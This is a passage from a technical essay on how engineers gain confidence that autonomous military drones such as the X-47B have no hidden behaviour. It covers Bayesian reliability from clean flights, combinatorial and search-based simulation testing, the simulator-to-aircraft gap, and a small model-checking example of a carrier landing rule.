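The last term in the denominator is the chance that the behaviour exists and the flights missed it. If the flights were almost certain to miss it, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to 1 and the answer is close to P₀. The table compares an engineer who starts undecided, at 50 per cent, with one who has good reasons to trust the design and starts at 90 per cent.

| Chance per flight, if present | Clean flights | Belief in absence, starting from 50% | Belief in absence, starting from 90% |
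|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 73.2% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 95.2% | 99.4% |

A hundred clean flights all but rule out a behaviour that would appear on one flight in ten, but they hardly change anyone's opinion about one that would appear on one flight in 1,000. The two engineers began 40 percentage points apart on the rarer behaviour and ended 38 points apart. The second engineer's confidence still comes mostly from whatever produced it before the first flight.

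Engineers find and remove common faults early, so the faults left in a mature program tend to be those that seldom appear.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

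They then ruled out several ways around the problem. One was to run the program much faster in tests than it runs in service. This would save little time with a flight-control computer, which already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use. It can help when inputs are rare. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

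Testers could also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one fix to less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

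Redundancy does not shorten the impossibly long observation needed to show that a system fails rarely enough. If three teams write separate programs, each wrong on one input in a million, and the aircraft follows the majority, then two programs will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. That figure assumes that the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so testers cannot calculate the joint failure rate from the separate rates and would have to observe the whole system.

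Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit using Bayes' theorem. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of a thousand more. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to start the test already believing that the program will achieve the million. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

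Looking back on this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that it began with requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour. This is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is less extreme than it sounds, because 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have roughly a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. The authorities nevertheless did not apply the limit to software because, according to their guidance, no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. They asked for good practice and documentation instead. Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is very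 difficult to demonstrate that way.

The X-47B carried no people, and military aircraft often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, so the airliner figure may be the wrong standard. A limit of one failure in a million hours is a thousand times more lenient. By the rule of three, supporting that limit at 95 per cent confidence still takes about 3 million failure-free hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for 342 years. A fleet of 100, each flying 500 hours a year, would need 60 years, which is longer than the Navy would keep it in service.

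### Where the assumptions fail

All of these figures are optimistic, because they assume independent flights, realistic conditions, unchanged software and observers who notice everything.

Test flights are not independent if they share a condition that decides the result for all of them. Suppose an unwanted behaviour always occurs near one type of ship's radar and nowhere else, and one carrier in ten has that radar. If every test takes place on one randomly chosen carrier, the chance of a clean record is 90 per cent, whether the aircraft makes ten landings or 10,000. The X-47B made its 11 arrested landings on two carriers. With two carriers chosen at random, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9² = 81 per cent.

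Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the effect of even slight doubts that test results are independent. Their model has one number for how often the software fails and another for how likely a failure is to follow a failure. The assessors in their study allowed a 5 per cent chance that good results tend to come in runs, for instance because the tests were too easy. As clean tests accumulated, the confidence these assessors could safely claim rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

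In the model, an enormous run of clean tests can make confidence in the software collapse. Any software with a real chance of failing independent tests will eventually fail one, so such a run makes it more plausible that something about the tests prevents failures from appearing. A flawless program would also explain the run, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor has some prior reason to think the software contains no faults. No drone programme is likely to fly often enough for its confidence to collapse, but the result is a good reason to vary the ship, the crew and the weather instead of repeating the same flight.

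Test conditions matter even if every flight is independent. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, uses a separate failure rate for each type of situation, because an overall average can hide a high rate in one of them. The X-47B's carrier trials of November 2013 included five arrested landings and took place partly in stronger winds than earlier trials. Even if all five landings were in strong winds, they would show only that the rate of trouble in such winds is below about 45 per cent. The dozens of earlier flights in gentler weather do not lower that figure unless someone can explain why the wind makes no difference.

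After a software change, earlier flights may no longer count as evidence. The X-47B's simulated missions, for example, were not all tests of the same program, because engineers corrected it along the way. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the count from zero after each correction can be too generous, although it looks cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, restate the 1997 example, in which an assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely wants 99 per cent confidence that the software will handle its next 46 tasks. This takes 4,602 successes in a row. Suppose the software fails on the tenth task and engineers fix it. If the assessor restarts from zero, testing ends after 4,612 tasks, but it takes 9,229 if the assessor counts the failure and assumes that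 the fix achieved nothing.

That rule protects against a useless fix but not against a harmful one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much damage a harmful fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time. Airbus's redesign of the A330's sensor filter was a harmful fix.

Finally, a test record can be clean because nobody noticed the behaviour. If observers recognise an odd behaviour with probability w when it occurs, clean flights limit only the rate of noticed events, and the upper limit on the behaviour's actual rate is 1/w times as high. For 100 clean flights, that limit rises from 3 per cent to about 12 per cent if observers would catch one odd turn in four. If the test oracle checks only the touchdown, w is zero for such a turn, and clean flights put no limit on how often it happens.

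### Counting what engineers already know

Engineers can fairly reply that they judge an aircraft by more than its flight record. They also know who wrote the software, which parts came from proven designs, what the reviewers checked and how earlier products turned out. In the formula, all of this goes into P₀.

Littlewood and Strigini took this reply seriously but thought it was worth less than people hope. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten projects and all ten met their targets. Someone who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance of an eleventh success at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent. That still leaves a one in 12 chance of failure, and it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which nobody can measure well for software. A good history and a clean test record together are better than either alone, but in their view not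 dramatically better. They preferred to design systems so that nobody has to rely on an extreme reliability figure for complex software, for example by adding a simple, separate safety mechanism.

There is also a practical difficulty with P₀. For a full Bayesian calculation, the assessor has to supply a whole curve rather than one number. This curve, known as a prior, gives the probability of every possible failure rate. Few people have evidence for its exact shape, yet the shape can determine the result.

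Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by requiring only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as a 90 per cent chance that the behaviour is absent. The assessor then reports the least favourable result from all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that an aircraft has no hidden behaviour and has no idea how often it would appear if it did exist. After 100 clean flights, what is the chance that the next 100 will be clean too? For any given q, it is

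(0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)²⁰⁰) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰).

The chance that the next 100 flights will be free of the behaviour is lowest, at 97.4 per cent, when q is about one in 140. If q were very large, the first 100 flights would have exposed the behaviour, and if it were very small, the next 100 would probably miss it too. An assessor who started at 50 per cent could claim only 82.8 per cent. For the next 1,000 flights, the first assessor could claim only 92.7 per cent.

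This caution can greatly increase the number of successes required. Salako and Muhammad reworked the example in which an assessor needed 4,602 successes. They kept only the original curve's probabilities that the failure rate was below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. With the least favourable curve that fitted these probabilities, the assessor needed 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape the original assessor had assumed for the curve.

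Under the same method, if the assessor has stated only how likely the software is to be faultless, one failure disproves that possibility. With nothing else to support it, the confidence the method guarantees drops to zero, and further successes never raise it. To regain confidence, the assessor needs evidence for a weaker claim, for instance that the software is very reliable even if it is not perfect.

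*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how incomplete records affect confidence in a self-driving car's safety monitor. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by failing to step in, as can a drone's wave-off system. The study found that a log that records failures without their type could support more confidence than a complete log would justify. With one set of starting beliefs, a single failure of known type permanently destroyed the assessor's confidence, but confidence could recover after a failure of unknown type. An assessor who does not know what went wrong cannot consider the most damaging explanation of it. This is a reason to distrust success rates based on records that describe failures only with phrases such as "technical problems".

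Their study assumes that somebody can judge each decision correctly, which is not always easy. When a monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not prove that the intervention was necessary. After an X-47B wave-off, for example, nobody could see whether the landing would have been safe.

Conservative inference can also give old evidence partial credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that has worked without failure in winter and now has to work in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less.

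A clean test record would probably count for less with the X-47B. The Navy moved from easier conditions to harder ones, so an assessor would struggle to justify 90 per cent confidence that the new conditions were no more dangerous. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, and its developers leave updates to future work. Earlier versions of conservative inference cover changed software, but only if the assessor has reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

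One response to these limits is to make predictions for shorter periods. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats a complete flight as one trial and compares about 1,000 test flights with the 100 million to a billion flights that an airliner type may make over its lifetime. The test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but combined with good prior evidence, they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. This limits how many aircraft are exposed while confidence is still low. However, flights carrying passengers or crews then serve as part of the test, and a rare behaviour may still appear years later, as one did on the A330.

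### Estimating how much remains unseen

The calculations so far have used only the fact that nothing went wrong. A flight record also shows how often the aircraft did something new. If even the latest flights keep producing new but harmless behaviour, future flights will probably produce more new behaviour.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects and want to know how many species they have missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied their statistics to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of behaviour as

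(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose engineers sort 100 flights of a drone by the order in which its software changed modes, and six of the patterns appear on only one flight each. The estimated chance that the next flight will show a new pattern is 6 per cent, because a flight picked at random from the 100 has a 6 per cent chance of showing a pattern that would be new to someone who had seen only the other 99.

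The estimate is useful even if no test has failed. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than new behaviour in general. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next test input exposes an error. This bound is still an estimate, and a rough one with 100 flights, because two more or two fewer unique patterns would have made it 8 or 4 per cent.

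A more serious weakness is that the estimate depends on how engineers sort the flights. If their only categories are "landed" and "waved off", and each has occurred many times, no category has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. Yet by the rule of three, a behaviour unseen in 100 flights could still occur on 3 per cent of flights. If the engineers instead record every movement of every control surface, no two flights are alike and the estimate is 100 per cent. The categories have to be fine enough to separate a dangerous behaviour from a normal one, which is hard when nobody has imagined the dangerous behaviour.

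The estimator also needs tests that are independent and resemble future use, so, like the rule of three, it fails when all the flights take place on one ship. It estimates how often new behaviour will appear, but not how much harm that behaviour will do. An unseen share of 0.1 per cent could consist of harmless variations in taxiing or include a dive into the deck.

Good–Turing estimation is better suited to automated testing, where a computer can run millions of inputs and sort the results by which parts of the code they reached. If 30,000 simulated missions produced 12 patterns that occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new pattern on the next mission would be 0.04 per cent. That estimate would apply to the real aircraft only as far as the simulator reproduces the interactions that cause trouble.

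## Searching for hidden behaviour by simulation and flight test

A simulator can fly far more missions than an aircraft can, but it cannot test every combination of conditions. Just 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the hook is down or the data link is working, have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A simulator that took one second over each would need 34 years.

That count leaves out quantities that vary continuously, such as wind, fuel and height. If engineers tested only ten values for each of 18 such quantities, one-second runs of all the combinations would take about 32 billion years, and a hidden behaviour might still occur only between the tested values. The count also assumes that the software responds only to the current state of the 30 settings. If its response also depends on what they were a moment ago, the number of cases grows by another factor of a billion.

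Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers cannot even draw a representative sample, because nobody knows how often each combination will come up in service. Their paper, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, concerns machines that build their own model of the world and work out their own courses of action, rather than simple devices such as anti-lock brakes. The X-47B, with fixed rules spread over millions of lines of code, falls somewhere in between. They mainly suggest searching the state space efficiently for problems, but warn that this might not be enough.

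### Testing combinations a few at a time

Combinatorial testing tries every combination of values within every small group of settings, rather than every combination of all the settings, so it needs far fewer tests. For example, thirty on-off settings form 435 pairs, each with four combinations of values, and eight tests can cover all of these combinations.

Eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two of the 30 settings. Every setting is off in the first test. Each setting is on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different group of four for each setting. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 30 settings. Any two settings are both off in the first test. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of four chosen from seven must overlap. Since the two groups differ, each setting is also on at least once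 while the other is off.

Eight tests cannot cover every combination for every triple of the 30 settings. Three on-off settings have eight combinations, so each test would have to give all 4,060 triples a new one, which is possible with four settings but not with 30. In the scheme above, two settings may be on together in only one test, and if a third is off in that test, a fault that needs all three on would be missed. Covering every triple takes more tests, but still far fewer than trying every combination of all the settings. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) covers every triple of ten on-off settings in 13 tests instead of 1,024.

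Whether testing pairs or triples of conditions is enough depends on how many must coincide before real software fails. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that failures in a variety of fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, about 40 per cent of failures needed only one particular value, another 30 per cent needed two, and almost 90 per cent needed three or fewer. It also describes a medical device error that needed four conditions, one of which was that 31 days had passed. In *Our Research Program*, NIST, the US standards institute where much of this work took place, gives six as the largest number of conditions needed for any failure in thousands of reports.

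Kuhn and colleagues claimed that tests covering every combination of six conditions would find every fault, but only in software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Their abstract also limits the claim to variables with a few discrete values. The software on Flight 72 met neither requirement. A test plan that recorded only whether spikes occurred could have covered every combination without trying the spacing that defeated the filter.

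The failure reports are also a biased sample. A failure that needs nine conditions at once will rarely happen, so it will rarely appear in a failure database, but aircraft makers worry about such rare events. One of the studies did examine aviation software, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, but NIST notes that researchers had planted the errors in it. The number of conditions needed to trigger those errors partly reflects the researchers' choices.

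The method can also be used to check tests that have already been run, which takes less work. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2013) showed how to measure what share of all pairs or triples of conditions an existing set of tests covers. Engineers could use this to list the combinations that have never occurred in a drone's past flights. For the X-47B, the list would show whether the aircraft ever shared the landing pattern with a piloted jet in a strong wind.

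### Letting each run choose the next

A combinatorial test plan is complete before the first run, whereas in a directed search a program uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. The search needs a simulator, a scenario generator that sets the weather, faults and traffic, a score for how close each run came to failure, and an optimiser that looks for scenarios that come closer.

Suppose a drone must never come within 500 feet of another aircraft. The generator can vary the wind, the delay on the data link and the moment at which the other aircraft turns. The score is the smallest distance between the two aircraft, minus 500 feet, so anything below zero is a failure. The first run scores 1,600. A longer delay lowers the score to 400, while a stronger wind changes nothing, so the optimiser keeps the wind fixed and varies the delay and turning time. After a few dozen runs, the score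 may reach −50. If the test had reported only "pass" or "fail", the first two runs would have had the same result, and the optimiser would have had no information that the longer delay brought the drone closer to failure.

Engineers call this kind of search falsification because it tries to show that a stated safety property is false. If it finds a failure, engineers can replay the scenario and see what went wrong. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret, because the optimiser may have settled in a region where every small change to the scenario raises the safety score, while a failure lies elsewhere. Engineers also cannot apply the rule of three to the clean runs, because the optimiser chose them and they are not a random sample of future flights.

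In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) used a learning program as the optimiser. Testers first write rules for how the drone should behave in each phase of flight. The program then picks actions, such as taking off or landing, observes what the simulated drone does and earns a reward that depends partly on how many rules the drone has broken. Over many attempts, it learns which actions lead the drone to break rules. It produced scenarios in which a drone running ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot, did not behave as expected. It also found four types of fault on the display of an industrial ground station.

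Such searches tend to return implausible failures, such as a gust, a sensor fault and a radio failure all in the same second. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by including probability in the score. Researchers at Stanford University and NASA developed it for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The simulator assigns a probability to each chance event, such as a slow response by a pilot, and the program looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. A failure that needs one event with a 1 in 1,000 chance ranks well above one that needs five independent events with a 1 in 20 chance each, because the chance of all five is only 1 in 3.2 million. In simulation, the researchers found encounters in which prototypes of ACAS X did not prevent a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally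 and 100 feet vertically. The ranking helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities they enter.

Fuzzing is a cruder method in which a program repeatedly alters valid inputs and records what breaks. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) applied it in *HIFuzz* to the mistakes people make with small drones. In spring 2023, one of their drones had crossed the virtual fence around its flying area and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had set no response for a fence crossing and had left the throttle in the wrong position.

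The researchers built a test space around this incident and one other, varying the flight modes, throttle positions, winds and fence settings. This gave about 160,524 combinations, not counting variations in the exact timing of each human action. They ran 700 tests with a simulated pilot, less than half a per cent of the total, sorted the results into nine groups and picked 29 tests for a person to repeat with a real handset and a simulated drone. In one of these, the tester switched to a less automated mode during a climb. The drone kept going until it was 377 metres up and more than 550 metres away, and the tester had to order it to land.

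### Looking for the point where behaviour flips

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) searches for places where a small change in the scenario changes the vehicle's behaviour, whether or not the new behaviour is a failure. Mullins and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the tool and tried it on unmanned underwater vehicles, as he describes in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018). He reasoned that testers learn little from scenarios where the vehicle is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

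The tester first chooses what may vary and by how much. RAPT simulates a batch of scenarios and sorts the results by outcome, such as whether the vehicle completed its mission and whether it stayed safe. To choose the next batch, it compares each candidate scenario with the most similar ones already run. It favours candidates whose neighbours had different outcomes, since a boundary probably runs between them, and candidates with few neighbours, so that it does not keep testing similar scenarios. At the end, it pairs similar scenarios that had different outcomes.

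In the main simulated trial, a vehicle had to survey three areas, surface to transmit data during a set period, stay out of a forbidden zone and return home. Eighteen quantities could vary, and about 880,000 of a million runs were valid. Two runs ended differently, probably because one had a slightly shorter transmission period. With the longer period, the vehicle used up its fuel trying to get round a barrier and never finished its surveys, though it stayed safe. With the shorter period, it stopped trying to get round the barrier sooner, saved fuel and completed the surveys. It then became stuck between the barriers and the forbidden zone, and as its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it straight through the zone.

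That is a good example of emergent behaviour, and few testers would have thought to look for it by shortening a radio deadline. It is weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is in real vehicles, because the team deliberately gave this one poor decision-making so that every outcome would occur.

On an artificial problem with two variables, 1,000 runs chosen by RAPT's basic method covered 59 per cent of the boundary region, against 32 per cent for evenly spread runs. With three variables, 3,000 runs chosen this way covered less than 5 per cent, though this was still more than three times the coverage of evenly spread runs. The figure for 18 variables is unknown because nobody knows where all the boundaries are. In the 18-variable trial, a gap of 0.01 on Mullins's similarity scale could mean a 27-minute change in starting time, so scenarios close together on the scale may not be very similar.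 RAPT is good at finding potential problems, but it cannot show that none remain.

### Judging behaviour that nobody expected

Every search depends on a score that somebody has to write in advance. This is a more severe form of the test oracle problem. If the score measures the distance between aircraft, the optimiser will get better at producing near-collisions, but it will miss a drone that keeps its distance while sending its position to the wrong ship. A directed search can be worse than random testing at finding an unknown kind of failure, because the optimiser concentrates its runs where the known kind seems likely.

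Mullins found a case of this. To study random errors, he simulated each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. In one scenario, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position determined whether it carried on or calculated that it had too little fuel and turned back early. The vehicle got home safely in about half the runs and hit an obstacle on the way back in the others. Yet the pass-or-fail score for the mission varied less in this scenario than in other parts of the test space, so a search guided by that score would probably have gone elsewhere. The change in behaviour became obvious only when he looked at how close the vehicle had come to the survey area. He then extended the analysis from two scores to 66, which helps, but someone still has to think of each score.

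People do not always recognise bad behaviour either. Four reviewers judged the 29 tests that Chambers and colleagues had sent them. They agreed at first that nine were problematic and eight acceptable, but disagreed about the other 12. In three tests the pilot pressed the switch that is supposed to stop the motors. One drone landed at once, another flew back to its starting point, and the third crashed after a conflict with its own autopilot. The second drone did no damage, but the reviewers decided that even a safe response was a problem if it was unexpected. After discussion they classed 19 tests as problematic and ten as acceptable.

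Engineers can do some of this testing without a complete list of correct answers. They can compare runs that ought to match, for example by flying a scenario and its mirror image and checking that the drone's paths mirror each other too. A mismatch deserves investigation even if both flights ended safely. Engineers can also record what the software perceived and why it chose an action. Sparrow and colleagues consider this essential for complex autonomous systems, because engineers cannot tell from a mission's result alone whether the machine misread its surroundings, reasoned badly or chose badly. With such records, they could identify cases where an aircraft like the X-47B landed well for the wrong reason.

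### Where the simulator and the aircraft part company

For several months, the drones that Chambers and colleagues were developing had a take-off bug that occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. If take-offs are independent, 20 real ones would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Extra simulated take-offs were useless, because the simulator evidently lacked whatever caused the bug. The researchers use this example to show that some failures, particularly race conditions, may occur only in the real world. Simulators often simplify the small variations in timing that produce such failures.

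Mullins encountered the gap when his team tested RAPT's results on the water at a naval range in Keyport, Washington, in November 2017. The team had prepared well by measuring the real vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use and building tide files from nearby oceanographic stations. It chose five pairs of scenarios from 120,000 simulated ones because it could run at most 24 tests on the water. The two scenarios in each pair lay on opposite sides of a boundary. The team also simulated about 2,000 small variations around the chosen scenarios and found more boundaries nearby.

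The real currents had almost no relation to the tide files, and the vehicle did not travel at its simulated speed. For two of the five pairs, both members ended up on the same side of the boundary, and the team had to adjust the scenarios by hand before the expected difference appeared. Bad weather limited another pair to a single run. The vehicle eventually showed all five of the targeted changes in behaviour, so the simulator had predicted correctly what the vehicle could do, although its predictions of when were less reliable.

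This result might have looked worse with a different choice of scenarios. The team favoured behaviour it could reproduce in the field, and left out intermittent software faults because testing them would have taken too long. Those faults were probably the most similar to the take-off bug.

The US military has a formal procedure for deciding how far to trust a simulation. David Cook, a computer scientist who had helped assess simulations of an airborne laser weapon, described it in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser (*David Cook on the VV&A process*). Specialists first verify and validate the simulation for its intended use. The head of the responsible organisation then signs a letter accrediting it for stated purposes and listing its limits. For example, a simulation of a laser beam may be valid only for daytime conditions or only for flat surfaces.

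Cook told a second-hand story about a simulation that calculated how much runway an aircraft needed. It was accurate for the conditions entered, but people relied on its result several hours later, when the air was hotter and the aircraft carried more fuel. An inexperienced pilot was also slow with the throttle, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Accreditation therefore does not mean that a simulation is correct in general. Cook said that no reputable expert would trust a single model in a life-or-death decision, and that people should compare independent models with one another and with real data. The stated limits matter especially in a search, because an optimiser that looks for extreme scenarios tends to move towards the edge of the range in which anyone has checked the simulator. Some of the apparent failures it finds will therefore be errors in the simulator, and it may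 miss real failures for the same reason.

The X-47B's team compared its simulation with real flight data. *Lessons Learned During Developmental Test of the X-47B Aircraft* (Loustaunau and Everson, 2012), a presentation by a Navy project officer and a Northrop Grumman test pilot, showed curves of the aircraft's rotation and sideslip from its second flight next to the simulated ones. They matched so closely that the presenters invited the audience to guess which was which. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduced the aircraft's normal movements on that flight, but much weaker evidence about how the software would respond to two messages arriving in an unusual order.

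### From the laboratory to the ship

Because no simulator includes everything, test teams add real parts in stages. Loustaunau and Everson set out the sequence for the X-47B:

- In the laboratory, engineers ran the software with real aircraft hardware and a simulated world.
- Piloted aircraft, including a King Air, a Learjet and an F/A-18D, then carried X-47B hardware and software as surrogates.
- The X-47B itself taxied and flew at Edwards Air Force Base to establish that it was airworthy.
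- On shore, the plan was to practise catapult launches, arrested landings and deck handling.
- Last came flights from land to the area around a carrier, and then operations on the ship.

The stages overlapped. During tests on the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower in 2011, for instance, a surrogate with a pilot aboard made the first automatic arrested carrier landings guided only by satellite navigation. This sequence helps in the search for hidden behaviour because testers can check the newest part first when something odd happens, and a pilot can take over during the surrogate stage.

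In flight tests, the surrogate aircraft sometimes responded to commands more strongly or weakly than the team expected from the simulations, or even in the opposite direction. The software also assumed that the aircraft would be exactly on its path. If it was slightly off when automatic control took over, the guidance behaved unexpectedly, and the crew usually had to resolve the problem in flight. This problem arose during a change of mode, as it did with the hypothetical drone that lost its link during a wave-off.

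The X-47B itself also behaved unexpectedly on the runway. It could not steer by braking one wheel harder than the other. When its two brakes gripped unequally, the aircraft swung to one side and the nosewheel steering reached its limit correcting the swing. The aircraft strayed slightly further off course than the test rules allowed. The team matched the brake valves more closely and continued at some risk, because a software fix would have required major changes. Poorly matched valves may count as a component fault, but the swing also depended on the steering and the lack of separate braking.

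The team had already cut the planned high-speed taxi runs from 19 to 11 because of the danger to the aircraft, and it cut them to four after the braking trouble. This was a reasonable way to protect one of only two aircraft, but it left fewer chances to find other unexpected behaviour at high speed on the ground.

Surrogate aircraft are also limited, because a Learjet can reveal a mistake in the landing guidance but not an interaction that depends on the X-47B's tailless shape. Loustaunau and Everson listed "unknown unknowns" among the difficulties of an aircraft whose makers must think of every "what if" in advance and program a response. Staged testing gives these unknowns more opportunities to appear while the consequences are still small, but it cannot show how many have yet to appear.

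### Real aircraft among simulated ones

Some interactions occur only when many aircraft are present, but filling the sky around a prototype with other aircraft is expensive and dangerous. Test ranges can instead fly the real drone while feeding its software data about partly simulated surroundings. Engineers call these tests live-virtual-constructive because they can combine real vehicles (live), simulators operated by people (virtual) and entities controlled entirely by computer (constructive).

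Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe a system of this kind called TACE. A ground station generates the simulated actors and sends them to the drone as though its sensors had detected them. A watchdog program on board checks the drone's state, such as its bank angle or its distance from other aircraft, against limits the test director set beforehand. If the drone breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control from the software under test and commands the autopilot directly. At Edwards, the team ran the two programs on separate small computers so that a fault in one could not disable the other.

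In one of the ten scenarios at Edwards, two real Lynx drones, both small, searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One drone found it and alerted the other, which flew over to help and came so close that there was a real risk of collision. The watchdogs stopped the hunt and sent the drones to separate holding points. Other scenarios involved a lost data link, excessive banking and forbidden areas, in increasingly difficult combinations.

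These tests were mainly a trial of TACE itself, and they showed that the watchdog could catch violations the team had arranged. Such a system removes one part of the simulation gap because the airframe, autopilot and wind are real, but the simulated actors still behave only as programmed. The watchdog could also stay on board after testing as a permanent safeguard. During tests, it allows scenarios that would otherwise be too dangerous, but each time it intervenes, it cuts off the behaviour that testers wanted to see. It also intervenes only when the drone breaks a limit that someone thought to set.

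## Proving that a behaviour cannot occur

Each flight or simulated run follows one path through an aircraft's state space, while a proof covers every path. If an engineer has proved that a program never divides by zero, there is no need to test more inputs for that error or to estimate its probability from clean test records.

Formal verification can prove that a behaviour cannot occur in a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The proof covers every state of the model, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out. The main methods are model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis.

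### A landing rule in 24 states

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. Suppose a carrier drone has three navigation sources, of which 3, 2 or 1 are valid at any moment. The deck is either clear or foul (something is in the landing area), and the software has four modes: approach, commit, wave-off and landed. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 states.

The drone begins in approach mode with three valid sources and a clear deck. At any time before touchdown, a source may fail permanently, but at least one always remains valid. The deck may also switch between clear and foul. During the approach, the software commits to landing if the deck is clear and at least two sources are valid. Otherwise, it waves off and tries again later. Once committed, the drone lands. The model stops at touchdown, so each landed state records the conditions at that instant.

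The safety property is "never touch down with a foul deck or fewer than two valid sources". Four of the 24 states violate it. In three of them the drone has landed on a foul deck, and in the fourth it has landed on a clear deck with only one valid source.

The checker starts from the first state, works out every state that could follow it, then every state that could follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. If none of the four bad states has turned up by then, the property is true of the model. If one does turn up, the checker prints the path that led to it, which engineers call a counterexample. In this model it reaches all 24 states, and the shortest counterexample has three steps:

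1. The drone commits to landing with three valid sources and a clear deck.
2. A vehicle rolls into the landing area.
3. The drone lands on a foul deck.

A tester who always fouled the deck during the approach would have seen a correct wave-off every time.

If the software can also wave off after commitment, right up to touchdown, the checker reaches 20 states, none of them bad, which proves the property. But the model then describes a drone that can climb away an instant before its wheels touch the deck. No real drone can do that, because its engine needs time to gain power.

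A more transparent proof keeps the commit mode unchanged and explicitly assumes that the deck stays clear and no source fails between commitment and touchdown. The checker now reaches 16 states, and again none of them is bad. The proof now depends on this assumption, which somebody has to support with evidence from outside the model. Suppose the committed phase lasts four seconds and nothing on the deck moves faster than 5 metres a second. The crew can then keep the deck clear by allowing nothing movable within 20 metres of the landing area when the drone commits.

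The designers could also relax the assumption about the sources by requiring all three to be valid before the drone commits. The proof would then still hold if one source failed in the last four seconds, but not if two did. However, a drone that had already lost a source could not land on the ship.

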